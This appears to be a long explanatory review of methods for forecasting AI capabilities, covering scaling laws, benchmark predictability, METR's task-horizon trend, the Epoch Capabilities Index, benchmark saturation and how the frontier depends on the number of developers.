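According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, using only models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much compute. Like Hoffmann's, the fitted curve had a floor below which loss could not fall, and GPT-4's final loss was close to the predicted value.

OpenAI also forecast a measure closer to a skill, GPT-4's pass rate on a set of Python programming problems called HumanEval. The pass rate is the share of attempts that produce working code. The company extrapolated from models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, assuming that the average of −log(pass rate) falls as a power of compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its forecasts before training ended. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate.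 The others were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems.

The report gives a task called Hindsight Neglect as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict. In this task, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. The task came from a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extrapolating from smaller models would have predicted the wrong direction. OpenAI lists no registered forecast for this task, so the reversal illustrates a limit of forecasting but doesn't count as a failed forecast.

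The GPT-4 forecasts are impressive because OpenAI made them in advance, using models trained with far less compute. However, the evidence is OpenAI's own account of a single model, and it includes no prediction intervals. Outsiders can't repeat the forecasts because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute.

### How wide the interval should be

Hoffmann and colleagues published intervals for their exponents, but the interval for the exponent that links the best model size to compute was far too narrow, at 0.001 wide. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, calculated that such precision would take more than 600,000 training runs, when the original team had probably done fewer than 500. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirmed the problem using data recovered from the original plot. The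 interval should have been about 0.045 wide. This correction did not overturn the advice to scale model size and training text equally. But when extrapolating over a 190-fold increase in compute, the recommended model size varies by about 27% across the corrected interval, compared with half a percent across the published one.

A much larger uncertainty arises because different curves can fit the same runs equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting procedure to four sets of runs from earlier research, then searched for other constants that fitted each set at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute, the compute required to reach a given loss differed between curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of this spread exists because the standard procedure doesn't reach the best possible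 fit. But on artificial data, two curves still differed 75-fold even though they could prove that both were within 1% of the best fit.

These factors are large because loss falls slowly as compute increases. With Kaplan's exponent, a 5% error in the loss corresponds to a factor of 2.7 in compute. A developer can therefore predict a planned model's loss quite well and still badly misjudge the compute needed to reach a particular loss.

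A forecast also depends on how well the small runs are tuned. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer chooses before training. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 a rough law appeared, and with 256 it was accurate. A law fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters then correctly predicted the loss at 268 million. Extending it much further worked less well. Separate estimates, each from 128 runs, agreed near the data but gave very different values for the floor E. Far from the data, the other two terms of the formula have shrunk, so E makes up most of the predicted loss.

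### Why success on a task is harder to predict

Loss is an average over many predictions. Kaplan and colleagues' main test set had 660 million tokens, and the model was given partial credit on each one. A benchmark may have only a few hundred questions and give no credit for a near miss.

Suppose an answer needs 20 correct steps in a row, and a model gets each step right independently with the same probability. The chance of a correct answer then depends on that probability as follows:

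| Reliability of each step | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

Someone who looked only at the final answers would see almost no improvement while reliability rose from 0.70 to 0.80, and then a sudden jump. Researchers call an ability emergent if models below a certain size score near chance and larger ones do much better. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and disappear under a metric that gives partial credit.

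If they are right, a forecaster should extrapolate the smooth metric and calculate the final score from it. This helps predict when a jump will happen, but small errors in the forecast of the smooth metric become large errors in the score. In the example, a forecaster who expects a reliability of 0.95 will predict a score of 36%. If the true reliability is 0.93 or 0.97, the score will be 23% or 54%. Some jumps also persist whichever metric researchers choose. And partial credit is of little use to someone who needs a complete working program.

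*Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) traces a further complication with multiple-choice tests to the probability that models place on wrong answers. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4 and the three wrong options 0.2 each, it picks the right one and scores a point. If one of the wrong options gets 0.45 instead, the model scores nothing, although the right option still has a probability of 0.4. To predict the score, a forecaster has to know how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change as models grow, and the loss doesn't contain that information.

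### How often task forecasts work

*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) measured errors in predicting performance on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, using results from eleven model architectures. Over a tenfold rise in compute, the average error was about 6 percentage points for a combined score on a set of hard tasks and about 18 points for individual tasks. The combined score is easier to predict because errors on different tasks partly cancel. An 18-point error is often large enough to change whether a tool is useful.

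*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier paper to see how often a simple law holds. It found a smooth relation between a model's loss and its score on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to use.

They also found that small changes in an experiment could change the type of trend. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores went up and down in one research group's experiments and followed a clean law in another's, although both groups had trained models on some of the same text. Their experiments differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Changing the text used to measure the loss could even reverse which training data seemed better for a task.

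The 39% depends on one set of experiments and one kind of formula, so it is not the share of all tasks that anyone could ever forecast. Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques may overcome the difficulties. Still, the figure means that a forecaster should check whether a law holds for each task before relying on it.

A more optimistic result came from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted accuracy Q directly from training compute:

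−log Q = A/C^α

OpenAI used the same form for GPT-4's pass rates. For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as zero. They fitted the law to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested it on models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2 percentage points. The largest error, 5.6 points, was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Krajewski and colleagues argue that errors compound in earlier methods, which predict the loss first and then use it to predict accuracy.

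Several things probably explain why the error was 2 points here and 18 in Owen's test. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple trained all the models themselves, with one design and one data mixture for each fit, while Owen combined results from different architectures. They also extrapolated less far and fitted the law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. This cutoff means the method can't predict when a model will first become able to do a task. Choosing the formula is also still a problem. A more flexible curve with a bend in it had a slightly larger average error of 2.5 points, but it was the more accurate of the two on six of the twelve benchmarks.

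Research from 2026 has not settled the dispute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of task scores as a challenge, and replaces the fixed formula with a trained neural network. *Small-Scale Experiments* partly reconciles the opposing views with the finding that models with equal loss have roughly equal capabilities, whatever their size or architecture, but only if they are trained on the same data. A developer can therefore use loss to choose between two designs trained on the same data, but not to predict how much a new mixture of data will improve the next model's scores.

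### Predicting single answers

Even when a scaling law predicts a model's average score, it does not predict whether the model will answer a particular question correctly. OpenAI noted that performance on an individual HumanEval problem can get worse as models grow, although the average improves smoothly.

To predict whether a model will get a single answer right, researchers train a separate predictor on the model's past successes and failures. Zhou and colleagues describe a data science team that wants to use language models to put messy records into a standard format. For each record, a predictor uses features of the text and of each model to estimate whether that model would succeed. The team then picks the cheapest model that is likely to be right, and rejects the record if none is.

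Such a predictor needs features that stay informative on unfamiliar tasks. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated questions on 18 scales, such as how much knowledge or reasoning they require. In tests on 15 language models and 63 tasks, predictors that used these ratings did better than predictors that learned directly from the questions' text, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. However, the ratings-based predictors still learn from a model's own answers, so they can't predict the performance of a model that doesn't exist yet.

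### When old test questions mislead

A fixed model can also become better or worse at its job because the questions change. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) studied this in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, using 19 open models and 12 datasets in which every question has a date. The datasets include patents, court decisions, medical papers and software vulnerabilities. They scored each model separately on each year's questions, then tried to predict one year's score from earlier ones.

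Predictions are less accurate when they rely on older evaluations. Benchmarks usually average questions from all years together. Using only the latest year instead cut the average error by about a third, and where scores were monthly, using only the latest month cut it by about a fifth. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the reduction was 45%, and a twelve-month-old score gave more than twice the error of a score from the previous month.

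Scores do not always change in the same direction. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, did better on newer questions about the news but worse on newer questions about which paper a scientific passage cites. A general discount for old evaluations would therefore correct the citation scores but make the news scores less accurate. The dates also affect which model a buyer should choose. Using methods that account for time, Thomas and colleagues picked a model more than two points below the best about half as often as they did using the pooled average.

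This was a slightly artificial backtest, because three of the twelve datasets end in 2019 or 2020, so even their "future" questions were years old when the models were trained. These cases show that the date of a question matters, but they are weaker evidence about how a model will do after its release. The LiveCodeBench result is closer to a test of performance after release, and it held up when Thomas and colleagues accounted for the models' training dates.

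### Reinforcement learning and computation at answer time

Forecasts from small runs work best when one developer controls everything that matters. The developer uses the same training recipe for the small and large models, knows the budget because it sets it, and can repeat small runs until most of the noise averages out. *Small-Scale Experiments* estimates that a single run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with four million. A forecaster predicting the best score that any developer will reach has none of these advantages.

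Training has become more complicated, even for a single developer. The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward as the model attempts tasks. For GPT-4, the reward came from human feedback, and OpenAI found that this stage made no difference on average to the model's results on multiple-choice exams. A forecast of those results could therefore be based on pretraining alone. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, so a forecaster needs to know how much computation goes into each stage and how the two stages interact.

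*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) proposes a joint law for pretraining and post-training. Its main test used models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters. The researchers removed all runs of one size, fitted the law to the rest, and predicted the missing runs. They also got low errors on two other sizes within that range. They advise readers to expect errors for models of one and two billion parameters to be at least as large as when the 680-million-parameter runs were left out. All of these models are very small compared with GPT-3, from 2020, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 250 times as many as the largest model in the test.

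Forecasters can also make predictions during a training run. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolates a proxy metric from early in the later training stages to a point further on. The error was largest on AIME, a mathematics competition, at about three times the average for the other four benchmarks. Forecasting in this setting is easier than planning a model from nothing, because part of the run is already available.

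A model's score also depends on how much computation it uses to answer a question. It can reason for longer, or make several attempts and keep one that passes a check. If each attempt at a programming problem independently had a 20% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 89% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so a forecaster has to measure how fast the score rises with more attempts.

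Krajewski and colleagues found that, on HumanEval, −log of the pass rate falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts, and falls faster for models with more training compute. Separate curves for training compute and attempts would therefore miss part of the effect. Their combined formula, fitted to smaller models and up to 32 attempts, had an average error of 2.8 points on larger models and more attempts. The formula covers repeated attempts by models without reasoning training, so it does not directly predict the effect of letting a model reason for longer.

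Forecasters predicting a model's score now have to specify how much computation the model may use per answer. The developer chooses that amount during testing. After release, it also depends on how much users will pay and how long they will wait.

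## Predicting the best models of the coming years

Forecasters predicting the best models two years ahead have to work from public data on released models, which includes their release dates, their scores and sometimes an estimate of their training compute. They can't run small versions of the future models, as a developer can for its own next model. Researchers have used the public data to make forecasts in several ways, and some have checked their methods against later models.

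### Backtests on later models

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) estimates how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of training compute. It uses the 98th percentile, the score that only 2% of models with that much compute exceed. The average would be too low, because many people adapt the same base model and most of their versions fall well short of the best, while the single highest score may be a fluke.

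An S-curve in the logarithm of training compute was fitted to a high percentile of model scores, using a lopsided penalty for errors. If a model scores above the curve, the penalty is 0.98 times the gap, and if it scores below, the penalty is 0.02 times the gap. A gap above the curve therefore counts 49 times as much as an equal gap below it, so the best fit runs near the top of the points. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve reaches 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

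The backtest used open models, whose parameters anyone can download, from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. It divided the models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others covering one quarter each up to March 2025. It fitted the curve to each period and tested it on the next one. On four benchmarks, the share of new models at or below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH, too many new models scored above the curve, most clearly in the earliest test, and IFEval had the same problem to a lesser degree.

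An error of 2 points is large when the target is 98% coverage. If coverage is 96%, twice as many models as intended beat the curve. Even an absurdly high curve would miss by only 2 points, because coverage can't exceed 100%. Zhang and colleagues also tracked the average penalty, which does rise when a curve is too high, and it was stable on the same four benchmarks. Taking compute into account helped modestly, with an average calibration error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

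The lead time in these tests was about three months, and Zhang and colleagues compared the periods only at levels of compute that occurred in both. Their result is therefore useful to a company estimating what it could build with a compute budget that others have already used. Forecasting the frontier means predicting the performance of models that will probably use more compute than any before them and that often come from developers who keep their models closed. The drift in mathematics is a reason for caution about such forecasts, because scores there rose without any increase in compute.

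*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compares six methods for predicting frontier models' benchmark scores. Each method starts from either training compute or release date and takes one of three routes to a score. The simplest route fits an S-curve directly from the starting variable to the score. The other two use a straight line to predict a general measure of ability, then an S-curve to convert that measure into a score. One such measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The other is PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, about 80% of it.

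They sorted 38 models by release date into four equal groups. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and then to the first three to predict the fourth. They counted errors only for frontier models. The typical errors (root mean square), in percentage points, were as follows.

| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
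|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute. Pimpale and colleagues suggest this is because it captures both growing compute and better methods, at least for the leading models. Each group had few frontier models, so this ranking of predictors is uncertain. For its actual forecasts, the team chose release date and Elo, partly because both are public for nearly every leading model, while most companies no longer disclose training compute.

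### Scoring the forecasts for January 2026

Those forecasts concerned agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. An agent's score depends heavily on its scaffold, the software that supplies the tools and instructions. With a simple scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The same model solved 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use it. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made separate forecasts for simple scaffolds and for the best ones.

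For January 2026, they predicted 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and 55% and 66% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. For RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, they had data only for ordinary scaffolds and predicted a score of 0.73, out of a maximum they put at 1.67.

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which was among the best results published by January. The forecast of 87% was about six points above that score. This is a good result for a forecast made roughly a year ahead, and the error is smaller than the method's typical error in the backtest. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too low, because their method does not account for models using more computation on each answer.

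Flaws in the benchmark complicate this comparison. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up 16% of the whole set, so a model that wrote correct code for every problem could still score only about 84%, while Pimpale and colleagues' S-curve had a ceiling of 100%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which inflates scores, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. A forecaster can therefore predict scores on it accurately and still learn little about how well models program.

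### How METR computes the task horizon

Unlike a benchmark score, the task horizon has no maximum, so a forecaster can in principle extrapolate it for as long as the trend lasts. METR's current version uses 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* describes the procedure. Engineers make timed attempts at each task, usually about four in total, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's human time. For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, METR used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI model then attempts the tasks several times, and a program scores the results.

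For each model, METR fits a curve for the probability p that it completes a task with a human time of t minutes:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer. At a success rate of 50%, the log-odds of success are zero, so the task length t is given by log₂ t = α/β. A hypothetical model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 would therefore have a task horizon of 2⁷, or 128 minutes. At a success rate of 80%, the log-odds are 1.39, and the model's horizon falls to 26 minutes.

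METR calculates each model's time horizon without using the time the AI takes or the model's release date. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons against release date, and the slope of that line gives the doubling time.

### Thirteenfold or three-hundredfold

The slope of the trend line depends heavily on its start date. In Time Horizon 1.1, the revised set of horizons METR published in January 2026, the doubling time was 196.5 days over the whole series since 2019 and 88.6 days for models released since 2024. The table extends each rate for two years. The last column starts from a horizon of 12 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and assumes a 40-hour working week.

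| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in two years | 12 hours would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 196.5 days | 13-fold | 4 weeks |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold | 14 weeks |
| METR, since 2024 | 88.6 days | 302-fold | 91 weeks |

Three forecasts use the same measurements and method but different rates of progress. By early 2028, AI models would complete half of the software tasks that take an engineer a month if progress follows the slowest rate, or half of those that take almost two years if it follows the fastest.

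We can't tell from statistics alone whether the seven-year or the two-year window is right. If the drift has never changed, the longer window is better, because under the random-walk formula, cutting the history from seven years to two raises the variance of a two-year forecast by about half. But if reasoning models caused a structural break in 2024, the longer window averages two different rates and estimates neither correctly. The gap between a 13-fold and a 302-fold increase is so large that a forecaster should probably give some weight to both, and therefore publish a very wide interval.

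Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, found a doubling time of about six months, or 16-fold growth in two years. They used item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test taker from one table of right and wrong answers. In their version the probability of success is:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Liu and colleagues fitted this formula to a table of results, about half filled in, from METR's tasks and four other benchmarks.

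Across 170 METR tasks, estimated difficulty rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, and the line explained 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to a task 2.26 times as long. This relationship made it possible to estimate human times for tasks that nobody had timed, and to calculate a horizon for the best model in each two-month window.

The agreement with METR's slower rate is partly built in. Liu and colleagues use METR's own timings to convert difficulty to hours, and their theoretical case for a straight line starts from METR's finding of exponential growth. They add evidence from thousands of results on other tests. Their formula also can't give a reliable difficulty for tasks that every model fails, which are the tasks forecasters of future models most want to place. For this reason, they left out the Cybench tasks that no model had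 solved.

METR's later corrections matter much less than the choice of window. In March 2026, METR fixed a problem in its statistical model, which cut its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is a third of a doubling, or about a month of progress at the fast rate.

Uncertainty about the starting point is a bigger problem. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, so the uncertainty about a model METR had already tested was as large as about two years of growth on the slower trend. Measuring a horizon requires tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. In June METR warned that its figures for another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, were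 not robust.

### The critics of the METR plot

One early complaint was that the original task set had too few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. Many of the 14 were hacking challenges or machine learning problems, which AI companies were already training their models to solve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) accepts part of this criticism, explaining that most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less and that METR had to build longer ones as models improved.

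In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that the people METR timed were too few, unrepresentative, and drawn from its own circle. He supports the first objection with METR's own paper: a program scores every task, none involves working with other agents, and few punish mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Office work often involves other people, penalties for mistakes, and limited resources.

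*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer on the chart, notes that one of METR's researchers has replied to the critics and holds that the central findings survive. A simple argument supports him on the growth rate. If the people METR timed were five times slower than experienced staff on every task, all the horizons would be too long by the same factor, and the doubling time would not change. But models would reach month-long tasks 2.3 doublings later than projected, which is about seven months at the fast rate and fifteen at the slow one. If the bias were larger for long tasks than for short ones, the growth rate would be wrong too.

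*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, an October 2026 statistical critique of METR's plot, tests whether equal steps in human time are equal steps in difficulty. It reanalyses the results of 26 models, replacing the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve shared by all the models. The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was little harder for AI than a two-minute one. A model therefore needed much less improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps on METR's chart.

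The flexible curve predicted success on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight line on all 12 of the paper's measures. METR had tried flexible curves earlier and found no benefit, probably because it fitted a separate one to each model. Most of the improvement comes from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so estimates for the latest models change little. The critique also does not dispute the exponential trend.

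The paper's most useful finding for forecasters is that its estimates of models' abilities, rescaled to fit but not converted into human time, almost exactly match METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of general ability at software tasks but a poorer measure of how long those tasks take people. The longest tasks now available take people about 30 hours, and nobody knows how difficulty relates to human time beyond that. If a month-long task is only a little harder for AI than a day-long one, a small gain in ability will greatly lengthen horizons. If it is much harder, horizons could stall while ability keeps rising at the same pace.

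### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, doesn't use human timings. It also relies on item response theory. Epoch AI gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, choosing the values that best reproduce all the known scores. With a slope of 1, for example, a model with an ability of 2 should score 88% on a benchmark of difficulty 0, 50% on one of difficulty 2 and 5% on one of difficulty 5.

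Epoch can place two models on this scale even if they haven't taken the same tests. If some models took both an old benchmark and a newer one, Epoch can use their scores to work out how much harder the newer one is, and then compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. But as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* notes, the resulting number has no everyday meaning. Readers can't tell from a ten-point increase what more a model could do.

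Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress clearly accelerated on several measures, including the index, around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. It warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check. In a related analysis with data up to December 2025, Epoch estimated that the frontier had been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate.

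Later models allow a rough check of that estimate. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 points in August 2025. Adding 15 points a year gives 166 for September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 167. The older rate of about 8 points a year would have given only 158 or 159. Part of this period was already in the data when Epoch made its estimate, so the test covers only about nine months. One success also doesn't show that the method is reliable. Still, a forecaster who had recognised the break in 2024 would have done much better than one who fitted a line to the whole series.

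In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

This can be consistent with steady progress among public models, because METR's figure includes models that Anthropic has not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the report, concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace, but argues that this reading fails once the internal models are included. A question about "the best AI model" therefore has to specify whether unreleased models count, and a forecaster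 outside the companies can check the answer only for released ones.

METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If so, a forecast based only on compute would have missed the acceleration. Outsiders can't examine METR's reasoning closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

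### When the tests run out

The index and the task horizon both need tests that the best models sometimes fail, but models now saturate such tests before a two-year forecast can resolve. In July 2025, when Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best model solved about 5%. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Between those dates, Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Anyone forecasting the July 2027 score would have had to specify which version they meant.

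Benchmark scores can also depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. At its release in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.5%. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used features designed by OpenAI to manage the model's working memory. The foundation treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models. The 37-point difference is several times the typical error in Pimpale and colleagues' backtest, so a forecasting question about this benchmark needs to specify the harness.

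Building harder tests is slow and expensive, so *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tries to get more information out of old ones. Two models may both answer a question correctly, but one more skilfully, and the difference might be visible in the transcript, the full record of the model's work. To test this, the paper simulates saturation with past models. It uses only questions that the three strongest models of one half-year all answered correctly, and estimates the ability of models released in the next half-year from the correct transcripts. It then compares these estimates with the new models' results on harder questions.

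The best method was to show another AI model two correct transcripts and ask which came from the more capable model. The resulting ability estimates had a mean squared error of 0.26 over 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, compared with 1.37 when every new model was assigned the average ability of the old ones. The comparisons cost $55 to $105 per half-year, far less than writing a new benchmark.

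When the simulation was made more like real saturation by counting only questions that all the old and new models had answered correctly, the method's error rose from about a fifth of the baseline's to about half. In science, the method did no better than the baseline. The AI judges' preferences are also questionable. In a physics example in the paper, the judge preferred the longer answer for its rigour but missed a mistake in it.

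These estimates depend on older models of known ability, and they deteriorate as those models age. The paper tested this in science, with models from early 2026 as the ones to be judged:

| Reference models from | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 0.25 |
| Early 2025 | 0.47 |
| 2023 | 10.39 |

With references from early 2025, the method did slightly worse than the crude average of models from late 2025. Estimates were just as poor when the judge worked backwards from newer models to older ones, so the cause seems to be that transcripts from distant periods are hard to compare, rather than progress itself.

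A change in how models work can do the same damage in a few months. In early 2025, the judges only had references from before reasoning models became common. In mathematics, their error was 0.24 for three new models without reasoning and 6.20 for five reasoning models, all of which they underestimated. Hiding the reasoning text removed only about half of the error. Reading transcripts can therefore keep a benchmark useful for longer while models change gradually, but it is least reliable just after an abrupt change, when forecasters most need a new measurement. It also requires the new model to exist, so it can only improve the starting point of a forecast.

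### Longer tasks and work without an answer key

METR has responded to saturation by adding harder tasks of a different kind. It titled its November 2026 update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

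Reinforcement learning is easiest to use on tasks where a program can check the answer, and METR's original tasks were all of that type. The short doubling time since 2024 may therefore be a poor description of progress on other work, which is a problem for anyone who extends the old trend. Estimating a separate trend for tasks that require judgment would take several years of measurements, which METR has only begun to collect.

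METR has also tried a measure in dollars, the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more. METR applied the measure to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that each one-percent speedup by human researchers cost about $2,500. Six AI models had horizons between zero and $3,300. The measure counts partial progress and has no maximum score, which should help it stay useful as models improve. But the human cost estimate is very uncertain, because METR based it on interviews with two contributors and on estimates by an AI model, and six models on one task are not yet enough to show a trend.

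*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, compares the benchmark trend with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their companies. It argues that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than those extrapolations or the AI 2027 scenario, a widely read forecast of very rapid progress, would imply.

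Four months is a short period for judging a growth rate. Staff also choose which tasks to give an AI, and if they give it harder work as it improves, its measured success will lag behind its ability. But the same selection will affect any firm that uses these models, and an AI's success on the tasks people actually give it is more relevant than its ability to a planner who wants to know how much work AI will do.

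## What a population of models and users adds

A planner could accurately forecast every model that developers will release in the next two years and still be wrong about AI as a whole. She would also have to predict how good the best of those models will be, how many people will find that none of them works, what groups of AI agents will do together, and how users' requests will change.

### The best of many attempts

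The frontier is set by the best model from any developer, and the best of several uncertain results is usually higher than the forecast for each of them. Suppose five developers' next models are each forecast to score 150 points on a capability index, with a standard deviation of 5. If the results are independent and normally distributed, the chance that at least one model exceeds 150 is 31 in 32, and the expected score of the best model is 155.8.

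The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of developers, in units of one developer's standard deviation.

| Developers | Expected best result, above the average | Standard deviation of the best result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.53 |

In the example, increasing the number of developers from 5 to 20 raises the expected frontier by 3.5 points, although the average model is no better. Epoch's index has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so on that scale the 3.5-point gain would equal nearly three months of progress.

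How far the expected frontier falls when a developer exits depends on which one leaves. It falls by 0.7 points if one of the five developers drops out before anyone knows how good its model is, but by 3.3 points if the one with the best model drops out. A forecaster who only counts developers will therefore underestimate the fall when the leading one pauses.

Developers buy similar chips and read the same research, so their results tend to rise and fall together. If the correlation between every pair is 0.5, the best model's expected lead over the average is about 30% smaller than if developers were independent. It falls to 0.82 standard deviations with five developers and 1.32 with twenty. To forecast the frontier from forecasts of single models, we would need to know how many serious attempts there will be, how widely their results will vary, and how strongly those results will be correlated.

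### How many large models there will be

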